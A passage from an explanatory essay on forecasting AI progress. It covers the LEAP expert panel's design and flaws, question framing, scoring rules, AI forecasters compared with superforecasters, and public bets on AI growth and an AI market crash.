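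- a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the forecasting method on past data

For a bet, the second and third items matter most. "A time horizon of 100 hours by 2028" becomes a question that can be settled only once the bettors name the version of the test and say what happens if METR replaces it.

Even a perfectly stable benchmark might be a poor measure of wider capability. Test-makers favour self-contained tasks with answers a program can check, but much valuable work lacks both features. Developers can also train their models on similar tasks, which may raise the score more than the ability the test was meant to measure. Costa therefore separates laboratory scores from field experiments, which measure what happens when people use AI at work.

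Ann and Bob could therefore give identical forecasts for every benchmark and still disagree about AI. Suppose both are 95 percent sure that some model will pass a demanding software engineering test next year. Ann thinks a model that passes could replace half the programmers at a typical company, while Bob thinks such a model would still need a programmer to decide what to build and catch its mistakes. Vitor's bet with Alexander could leave a similar disagreement unsettled. Vitor had seen the garbled pictures as a sign that the systems lacked an internal model of the world, and someone could still hold that view while accepting that the later pictures are correct.

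If Ann and Bob's forecasts of the scores agree, they have to find a consequence they disagree about, such as how many programmers a named group of companies will employ in 2029. This bet would be closer to their disagreement, but they would wait longer for the result. They would also find it harder to say how much of the result was due to AI, because employment also depends on interest rates, demand for software and managers' willingness to change how they work.

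## Collecting forecasts from experts, forecasters and the public

A bet needs two people who disagree and are willing to risk money. Someone with a well-written question can instead ask hundreds of people for forecasts. She has to choose whom to ask, what form their answers should take, what to reward them for and how to combine their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue roughly monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and reports on the first three surveys. Each survey has five or six questions, and panellists explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster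 spent 90.

### Whom to ask

LEAP's organisers wanted to survey the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, using citation counts, contributions to leading AI models and jobs at prominent think tanks. By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others were very accurate on the website Good Judgment Open.

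Knowing a field doesn't make someone good at putting probabilities on events. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters. In rough order, the best guides are past accuracy, closeness to the consensus of other forecasters, behaviour such as how often someone updates a forecast, tests of reasoning and personality, and, last, measures of expertise such as degrees and publications. Much of the evidence comes from geopolitical tournaments, where a diligent amateur can find most of what matters in the news. Technical knowledge may help more on questions about AI, and asking both experts and skilled forecasters would show whether it does.

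So far, forecasts have differed less between groups than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters largely agreed, and that the four kinds of expert hardly differed. The public expected slower progress on most questions. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10 percent.

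The people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. LEAP's expert lists held about 4,000 names, and fewer than a tenth of them completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of those who responded. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited and 8 percent of respondents. The organisers weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances. If effective altruism were the only imbalance, each affiliated expert would get a weight of 0.5 (14/28) and everyone else about 1.2 (86/72). With several imbalances, a procedure called raking adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the weighted share for each is close to its target.

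The weights barely changed LEAP's main results. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics the organisers measured had little effect, but weighting can't correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded. Economists who think forecasting AI is a waste of time will probably decline the invitation whatever their age or employer, so their opinions will be missing from the results.

Panels also lose members. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, and by another 4 percent before the third. But a panel shows whether people have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both wave 1 and wave 8, nine months later. Both waves asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale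 where 7 is "technology of the decade" and 8 is "technology of the century", like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise, but those who stay on a panel for nine months may not be typical of those who joined it.

### What form the answers should take

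The phrasing of a question can affect the answers more than the choice of panellists. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine learning researchers several times since 2016, tested the effect of phrasing by giving different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups. In 2016 it asked some researchers when machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of matching humans at every task, and their median answer was in 40 years. It asked others how probable this was within 40 years, and their median answer was only 30 percent. People gave later forecasts when asked for a probability than when asked for a date.

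The wording of the event made an even larger difference. In the 2023 survey, one version of the question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, this had an even chance of happening by 2047. Another version was about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation, and the even-chance date was 2116. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) cites the 69-year gap as evidence of how much wording matters. A LEAP author replied that people can reasonably deny that automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations. That may be true, but it would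 be surprising if the distinction explained a gap that large.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to the format of the question. Bouchard describes an earlier survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they completed the phrase "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Most of these people probably had no settled number in mind and worked one out from the way the question was presented.

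Even helpful background information can steer the answers. LEAP shows its panellists past data for each question, which saves them time and gives everyone the same starting point. For the question on work hours, they saw that generative AI assisted with 2 percent of hours, a figure from an early version of an academic paper. The revised version implies about 4.1 percent. The median forecast was 18 percent, nine times the figure shown. A panellist who reached that forecast by multiplying the figure by nine would have answered about 37 percent if she had started from the revised one.

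Survey organisers can't remove framing effects entirely, but they can measure them by randomly assigning respondents different wordings, as AI Impacts did. If they mainly want to track changes in opinion, they can keep the same wording from year to year and hope that its effect stays constant.

Asking people for a range shows how sure they are, and often that they are too sure. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Most asked for a 90 percent confidence interval, a range that the reader thought 90 percent likely to contain the answer. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could give a range as wide as 0 to 100 percent, but most chose narrow ones. No value fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half would miss the answer whatever it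 turned out to be. A well-calibrated group could be unlucky on one question, but Carlini found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, years before any of the answers were known.

### LEAP's question about AGI

LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. LEAP defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

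- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

LEAP's panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They also estimated when this would happen, if it did. The median probability was 80 percent for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' median estimates were a 25 percent chance by the end of 2039 and a 75 percent chance by the end of 2065.

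The experts' 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing at some point this century. Someone whose answers match the expert medians would put the overall probability of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the even-chance date would be around 2057. The calculation is rough because there may be no single expert who gave all the median answers.

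The question also requires a *metaprediction*, a forecast of what other people will say. A panellist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040, but that her colleagues will argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. Finally, panellists are given fixed probabilities and supply the years. In the 2016 survey, this format produced earlier dates than fixing the years and asking for probabilities.

### What to reward

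LEAP pays experts about $167 for each survey they complete, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8. To reward accuracy as well as participation, it also offers prizes based on proper scoring rules, with a different rule for each type of answer. It scores probabilities with the Brier score and single numbers by their squared distance from the outcome. A forecaster minimises her expected squared error by reporting her expected value for the quantity.

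For percentiles, LEAP uses a lopsided penalty. A person's 25th percentile is the value that she thinks the outcome has a 25 percent chance of falling below. One penalty that rewards an honest answer is 0.75 for each point by which her forecast is too high and 0.25 for each point by which it is too low. Let F(x) be her probability that the outcome will be below x. Raising her forecast slightly from x adds to her expected penalty at a rate of 0.75 × F(x) and reduces it at a rate of 0.25 × (1 − F(x)). The two rates are equal when F(x) = 0.25, so her expected penalty is lowest at her real 25th percentile. For the 50th percentile, errors in both directions are penalised equally, so someone who wants to minimise her expected absolute error should report her median.

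A proper scoring rule can stop encouraging honest forecasts if the organiser gives a large prize to whoever has the best score. Suppose 100 people forecast five unrelated events, and the one with the lowest total Brier score wins $1,000. All of them believe each event has a probability of 0.7. If they all report this, they tie, and a draw gives each a 1 percent chance of the prize. But if one contestant instead reports 1 for every event, she wins outright if all five happen, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If one event fails to happen, her total penalty is 1 and everyone else's is 0.85, so she loses. Exaggerating raises her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30 per question but makes her seventeen times as likely to win.

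Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007). An organiser can avoid it by paying everyone in proportion to their score, or by giving better forecasters more tickets in a lottery for a fixed prize. Asking more questions also helps, since nobody is likely to win a contest of a hundred questions by answering 0 or 1 to all of them. However, milder exaggeration may still improve a forecaster's chance of winning when only first place earns a prize. There is reason to be wary of anyone whose reputation rests on winning one short contest.

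### Combining the answers and checking them

LEAP usually reports the median answer, which outliers hardly affect. If five people put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 40 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 9.2 percent, with 8 of those 9.2 points coming from one person. Using the median limits the error if she misread the question, but it also gives her answer little influence if she knows something the others don't.

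When people divide 100 percent among several outcomes, the median forecasts may not add up to 100. Suppose three panellists give slow, moderate and rapid progress the probabilities (60, 30, 10), (20, 60, 20) and (10, 20, 70). The medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to 70. The means add up to 100, so LEAP uses means for such questions.

Neither figure shows how much the experts disagree or how unsure each of them is. The variance of the pooled forecasts equals the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between the means of those forecasts, so statisticians can separate the two. In LEAP's forecasts of AI-assisted work hours in 2030, the pooled standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and uncertainty within forecasts accounted for 53 percent of the variance. The standard deviation was therefore about 16 points within a typical expert's forecast and 15 points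 between experts. Across all LEAP's questions of this kind, the split was 49 percent within and 51 percent between. A policymaker who consults only one expert will therefore miss about half the variance, even after accounting for that expert's own uncertainty.

Pooling forecasts can also make a group seem less sure than its evidence warrants. If two people start from even odds, find independent pieces of evidence and each arrive at 0.7, their average is 0.7. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3, however, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.84. People on an AI panel have often read the same papers and benchmark results, so the right adjustment is usually smaller and hard to estimate.

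Before combining forecasts, an organiser can check whether each person's answers are logically consistent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use three tests in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and so must those of any complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes. If one event implies another, it can't be more probable than the other, so a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

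Yuan and colleagues ran the tests on an AI forecasting system, which often failed them. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set improved its Brier score by 2.8 percent. When an untrained language model reconciled the answers, the contradictions vanished but the score got 4 percent worse. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast did best, removing more than four-fifths of the inconsistency and improving the score by 9.3 percent. So an organiser who finds a contradiction in a person's answers should probably ask her to look at her reasons again, because the arithmetic can't show which answer is wrong.

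### Questions that nobody can score in time

Waiting until 2100 to reward a forecast about 2100 is impractical. Murphy and colleagues list several methods that reward forecasts based on other people's answers instead of the outcome.

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses two groups of skilled forecasters who cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer she gets. She knows that the other group has similar evidence and is trying to predict her group's answer. The truth is the obvious answer for both groups to converge on, so her best guess about the other group's median should be close to her best guess about the truth.

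The method fails if a panellist thinks that the others share a mistake. Suppose her own credence is 0.3, but she is sure that the other group's median will be 0.1. Under a squared penalty, she loses 0.04 if she reports her real credence and nothing if she reports 0.1. This is worrying for AI, where the most valuable panellist may be one who has seen something that the rest have not. However, Atanasov and Himmelstein ranked agreement with the consensus second among signs of skill, behind only past accuracy.

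The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is meant to protect minority opinions. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of her score is high if her answer is more common than the group predicted. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. A second part rewards her for predicting the shares accurately.

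The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a survey asks whether AGI will exist by 2040. Believers expect 35 percent of the group to say yes, while doubters expect 20 percent. If 35 percent say yes, that answer scores ln(0.35/0.243) = 0.36, where 0.243 is the geometric mean of the group's predictions, and no scores −0.13. If 20 percent say yes, that answer scores −0.11 and no scores 0.04. Believers and doubters therefore both expect to score best by answering truthfully. If 40 percent say yes, believers score 0.47 and doubters −0.20, because yes was more popular than the group had predicted.

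The method needs a large group whose members reason in this way from a shared starting point, and few respondents will understand the logarithms. It also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a whole profession could sincerely believe something false and earn excellent scores.

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of a distant event if some earlier, observable event happens. The organiser can score the forecast once the later outcome is known, but voids it if the earlier event doesn't happen. Even before scoring, the answers show which evidence would change people's minds.

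In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress, measured by a combination of computing power and better algorithms, would reach three times its 2018–2024 pace at some point before 2029. The median forecast was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. Participants then forecast again, supposing that tests had shown AI systems beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Most of the disagreement about faster progress was therefore about whether AI systems would reach this level, which a test could show. Participants would have learned little from success on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027.

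These figures allow another check on whether a person's forecasts are coherent. Her overall probability can't be lower than the probability she gives the condition multiplied by her conditional forecast. Someone who says 8 percent overall and 18 percent given the test result can't coherently give that result more than a 44 percent chance (0.08/0.18).

The pilot had less success with the consequences of faster progress. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap stayed wide even when everyone assumed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The two groups seem to disagree about how society works, and no AI benchmark will resolve that. The exact medians are not very reliable, because there were 18 participants and some of their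 answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

*Short-run indicators* are near-term questions used to compare how well different views of the world predict events. LEAP asks questions with deadlines from the end of 2025 onwards, partly so that its organisers can compare people's early accuracy with their long-range forecasts. Suppose one school of thought gives each of four independent developments a probability of 0.7, a rival school gives each 0.4, and three of them happen. That result is (0.7/0.4)³ × (0.3/0.6), or 2.7, times as probable under the first school's view as under the second's. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should now put 73 percent on the first. But this comparison tests only their short-run views. A forecaster who extends trends well could be right about every benchmark until 2028 and still be wrong about 2040 if the trends stop.

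### How a share of panellists became a probability

The first wave of LEAP's survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of that year, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent. The report wrongly described this prediction about panellists' choices as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

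Bouchard spotted the mistake in November 2025 and used an election to explain it. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote, her chance of winning is not 55 percent, and may be 90 percent. Likewise, a panellist would write 23 whether she was certain that 23 percent of her colleagues would choose "rapid" or only thought it possible.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked out what a careful respondent should have answered. Take someone whose credence in rapid progress is 0.23. She expects that 90 percent of the panel will say "rapid" if it happens, and that 20 percent will say so even if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers of this type by squared error, so she should report the average share she expects:

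0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

If LEAP used absolute error, she should report her median instead, which is 20 percent because she thinks there is a 77 percent chance that the share will be 20 percent. Anyone else with the same view of the panel and a credence below 0.5 would also answer 20 percent.

Let c be a person's credence in rapid progress, h the share of panellists she expects to say "rapid" if it happens, and f the share she expects to say so if it doesn't. If she is scored by squared error, her best forecast of the share who will say "rapid" is ch + (1 − c)f. An observer who sees only her forecast can't work out c, because h and f are also unknown.

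| Panellists expected to say "rapid" if it happens / if it doesn't | Best answer for a credence of 0.23 | Credence behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 23% | 0.23 |
| 90% / 10% | 28% | 0.16 |
| 90% / 20% | 36% | 0.04 |
| 60% / 5% | 18% | 0.33 |

The report's interpretation is correct only in the first row, where the panel is unanimous and always right. But many respondents probably didn't do any of this arithmetic. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. So some of the answers may be plain probabilities, as the report treats them, but nobody can tell which.

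LEAP asked panellists to forecast the panel's own votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the votes can be counted and good forecasts rewarded. Karger, a LEAP co-author, also argued that a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully forecast what colleagues will say. That is true, but one number can't show both what panellists believe about AI and what they believe about their colleagues. titotal suggested asking for each separately, which seems clearly better. Answers to the direct question about AI would earn no accuracy prize, but they would record the belief most readers want to know.

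The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". It maintained that the mistake had little effect on its main findings, which rest on several questions. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the problem because respondents give the probability that more than half the panel will agree. Their answers still reflect their views of the panel as well as their views of AI.

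Bouchard also complained, in a point the correction does not address, that even the "slow" scenario has AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee. Someone who expected AI to stall could only choose "slow", and the label may have led others to regard such advances as the minimum. A co-author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. That shows how widely people disagree about present systems, but it is not a reason to omit an option for little or no progress.

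### AI systems as forecasters

Organisers can now also collect forecasts from AI systems. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a probability of 7 percent and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

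People disagree about whether such systems are as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results on this test were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' results. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several more systems. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

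The institute tested the assumption that Cassi's system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. The data were consistent with equal accuracy but also with a small gap in either direction, so "indistinguishable" here doesn't mean "equal". The institute also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

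Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It said that teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. It also complained that many "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were simple matters of statistics. Its most serious objection was that an AI system may merely copy the market prices it sees. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

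The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants directly with market prices. Of 527 forecasters on the test by 11 August 2026, none had clearly beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. This supports Good Judgment's doubts about what the market questions measure, but it is also awkward for the company, because its own superforecasters did not clearly beat the price.

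Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison between ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring season, in which the two teams answered 99 of the same questions. For a question that comes out yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bots' probability and h is the humans'. A score of zero means the teams tied.

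| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, since e to the power −0.20 is 0.82. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer figures. The professionals' lead that season was far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited the large human lead in Metaculus's contests as evidence against parity, but that lead largely disappeared in the 2026 seasons. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer season.

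In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) says that the best language models are now close to the best people at forecasting social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, so he is not neutral, but the Metaculus scores are consistent with his view.

On short-term questions, an organiser can reasonably treat a good AI forecaster as roughly equal to a very good human one. There is much less evidence about how AI forecasters perform on the long-range questions that panels like LEAP ask. Alexander asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1 and 2.2 percent. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, did not accept these numbers because the question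 was unlike any on which the systems had proved themselves. He admitted that this looked bad, but his reason is fair, and it applies equally to human superforecasters.

Adding many AI systems to a panel helps less than adding many people, because the systems often share the same models and news sources, which makes their errors more alike. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single forecaster. For example, averaging ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance to 37 percent of one person's. Averaging ten bots with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it only to 82 percent, and adding hundreds more would not get it below 80 percent. Adding weak bots can also make the average worse. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals,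 while a team of the ten best scored −0.26.

AI forecasters are more useful for testing the survey questions. An organiser can give the same system ten wordings of a question, in separate sessions with no memory of earlier answers, and check whether the forecast changes. A human panellist asked the same question ten times would remember her earlier answers. The organiser should still report the AI forecasts separately from the experts', because a combined median would not show what the experts believe.

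## Bets between two people

Two people who disagree about AI can bet without an exchange or organiser. A careless bettor loses her own money, whereas a panellist who forecasts carelessly loses at most a small prize. Bets on AI have ranged from $100 to $200,000. How much an outsider can learn about the bettors' beliefs depends on the terms.

### Setting the terms

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on whether AI would soon cause explosive economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill win if inflation-adjusted US economic output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so the implied probability of such growth is 60/300, or 20 percent.

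The odds must imply a probability between the two people's credences in the event, or one of them will refuse the bet. Let q be that probability, p the credence of the person betting on the event, s the credence of the person betting against it, and T the combined stakes. The first person expects to gain (p − q)T and the second expects to gain (q − s)T. These gains add up to (p − s)T whatever the odds, so the odds only determine how the two people split that total.

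Setting the price halfway between the two credences gives both people a reason to misstate them, even though it seems fair. Suppose one has a credence of 0.3 and the other 0.1. If both are honest, the first pays 20 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. If she claims a credence of 0.2, she pays 15. What people say while they negotiate is therefore poor evidence of what they think. They could instead adapt the matching method. Each privately writes down the worst price they would accept, a third person draws a price at random, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept that price. Neither can change the price by lying, but if it can be anything from 0 to 100 cents, these two will fail to bet four times in five.

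The size of a stake can also indicate how likely the bettor thinks she is to win. If the value of money to her grows as the logarithm of her wealth, the Kelly criterion gives the best fraction of her wealth to risk as (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is her credence and q is the price in dollars of a bet that pays $1 if she wins. With a credence of 0.3 and a price of 20 cents, she should risk an eighth of her wealth. An observer who knew she had $80,000 and saw her choose to risk $10,000 could work backwards to 0.3, instead of learning only that her credence was above 0.2. Few people bet so methodically, and outsiders rarely know how much wealth they have. Comparing a stake with the bettor's income is still useful, because losing $1,000 matters more to someone who earns little.

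The growth bettors measure growth in output per person from its previous peak, so that recovering from a recession doesn't count. Otherwise, a 14 percent fall followed by a full recovery would count as 16 percent growth. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If the result is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the government's third estimate.

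Their arrangements for a judge are weaker. They will choose a neutral arbiter only if a dispute arises, when each side will know which ruling it needs. Alexander and Vitor avoided this problem in their bet on image generators by naming a judge at the start. Some bettors trust each other enough to do without a neutral judge. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will transform the world economy by 2044. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has bet publicly for years, is both a party to that bet and its judge.

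Bettors also have to decide who holds the money. The growth bettors keep their own stakes and rely on one another's reputations. The website Long Bets prevents default by taking both stakes in advance and giving them to the winner's chosen charity. But half the investment growth goes to the foundation that runs the site, according to Gwern Branwen's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. If the fund earned 6 percent a year, $1,000 would grow to about $1,340 in ten years instead of $1,790. Strangers may need such protection, but people with public reputations can usually do without it if they publish the terms, as the growth bettors did.

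### A bet on an AI crash

Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced a bet on the Effective Altruism Forum. Remmelt, who wants communities to organise against AI companies, pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, pays $25,000 if there is one. A crash means that at least two of these conditions hold:

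- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has data centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The implied probability is 5/30, or 16.7 percent. Remmelt gave himself about a 25 percent chance of winning, and Abramovitch gave him about 4 percent. By their own estimates, their expected gains were:

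Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500

Abramovitch: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800

Both men had good reason to accept the bet, although only one could gain. Their acceptance alone shows only that Remmelt probably put the chance at 16.7 percent or higher and Abramovitch at 16.7 percent or lower. The figures of 25 and 4 percent are what the two men said they believed, and neither stood to lose anything by misreporting them. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which turned his expected gain into an expected loss of $1,250. He kept to the bet, so it is evidence only of what he believed when he made it.

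The terms also didn't match Remmelt's opinion well. He and Abramovitch explain that Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, and thought subscription revenues might hold up. He suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid figures that interest rates or tariffs could affect. Remmelt was also asking for long odds, and accepted the revenue criteria as a compromise.

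The criteria can no longer be met. In early 2026, a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* cited press reports that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, more than eight times the threshold. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year by the end of 2025. The commenter calculated that both companies had already passed their 2026 thresholds too. Abramovitch agreed and said he had asked Remmelt for payment. Nvidia's revenue has also stayed far above its threshold, with $107.6 billion in quarterly data centre revenue reported in November 2026. AI revenue did not collapse by 2026, but Remmelt's prediction about investment by 2029 is still open.

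### The case for betting, and why people refuse

The economist Alex Tabarrok made the best-known argument for betting during the 2012 US election, after the public editor of the *New York Times* criticised the forecaster Nate Silver for offering to bet on his own forecast. In *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, Tabarrok (2012) replied that the newspaper should require its pundits to bet. He later explained the slogan in *Bets and Beliefs*, arguing that people who talk carelessly lose more bets, so the prospect of losing money discourages careless talk, just as a tax discourages the thing taxed.

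In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Tabarrok proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied. It would pick a side at random and tell him which only after the election, so he would have no reason to favour either candidate. If Silver's credence is p and he publishes r, the newspaper buys or sells a $1 contract for him at price r. His average gain is zero whatever he publishes, because the two sides cancel. But the variance of his gain is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which equals the expected Brier penalty and is smallest when r = p. The bet therefore gives him a reason to publish his true credence only if he dislikes risk.

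In a post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan (2013) argues that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. He describes people who say they are sure of an election result, refuse to bet at 100 to 1, and then offer to bet at even odds. Someone who risks $100 to win $1 needs to be at least 99 percent confident to break even, while even odds require only 50 percent. One of his explanations is that the prospect of losing money makes people admit to themselves how little they know. This is probably the most useful effect of a challenge to bet, and it happens even if nobody bets.

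The result of a single bet shows little about who understands the subject. Caplan concedes this in a post on Econlib (2017) but thinks a long record is telling. He had won all 14 of his bets by then. If each had been a coin toss, his chance of winning them all would have been 1 in 16,384. If he had chosen bets that he was 95 percent likely to win, it would have been 49 percent. A record is therefore impressive only in relation to the odds. Commenters on his blog have suggested that his real skill is finding people who will make bad bets.

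Sincere people have many reasons to refuse a bet. Negotiating terms takes time, and the proposer usually chooses a question that suits them. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, notes that well-known people receive too many challenges to answer. Others have no money to spare, or think it wrong to profit from a disaster. The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas, and suggested that scholars' investments are their real bets. Caplan replied, also on Econlib, that a portfolio covers only a narrow range of questions, all bundled together. He is right that owning an index fund reveals hardly anything about someone's view of AI, but Cowen's worry is justified for people who are still thinking a question through.

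Refusing a bet is poor evidence of insincerity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 20 percent of people who sincerely hold an opinion would accept a fair public bet on it, compared with 5 percent of people who don't. An observer who starts at 50 percent confidence that someone is sincere should move up to 80 percent if the person accepts, but only down to 46 percent if the person refuses.

### Bets on catastrophe

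Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to accept an ordinary bet on it, because she could not collect if she won. *Betting on bad futures* explains a remedy that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives.

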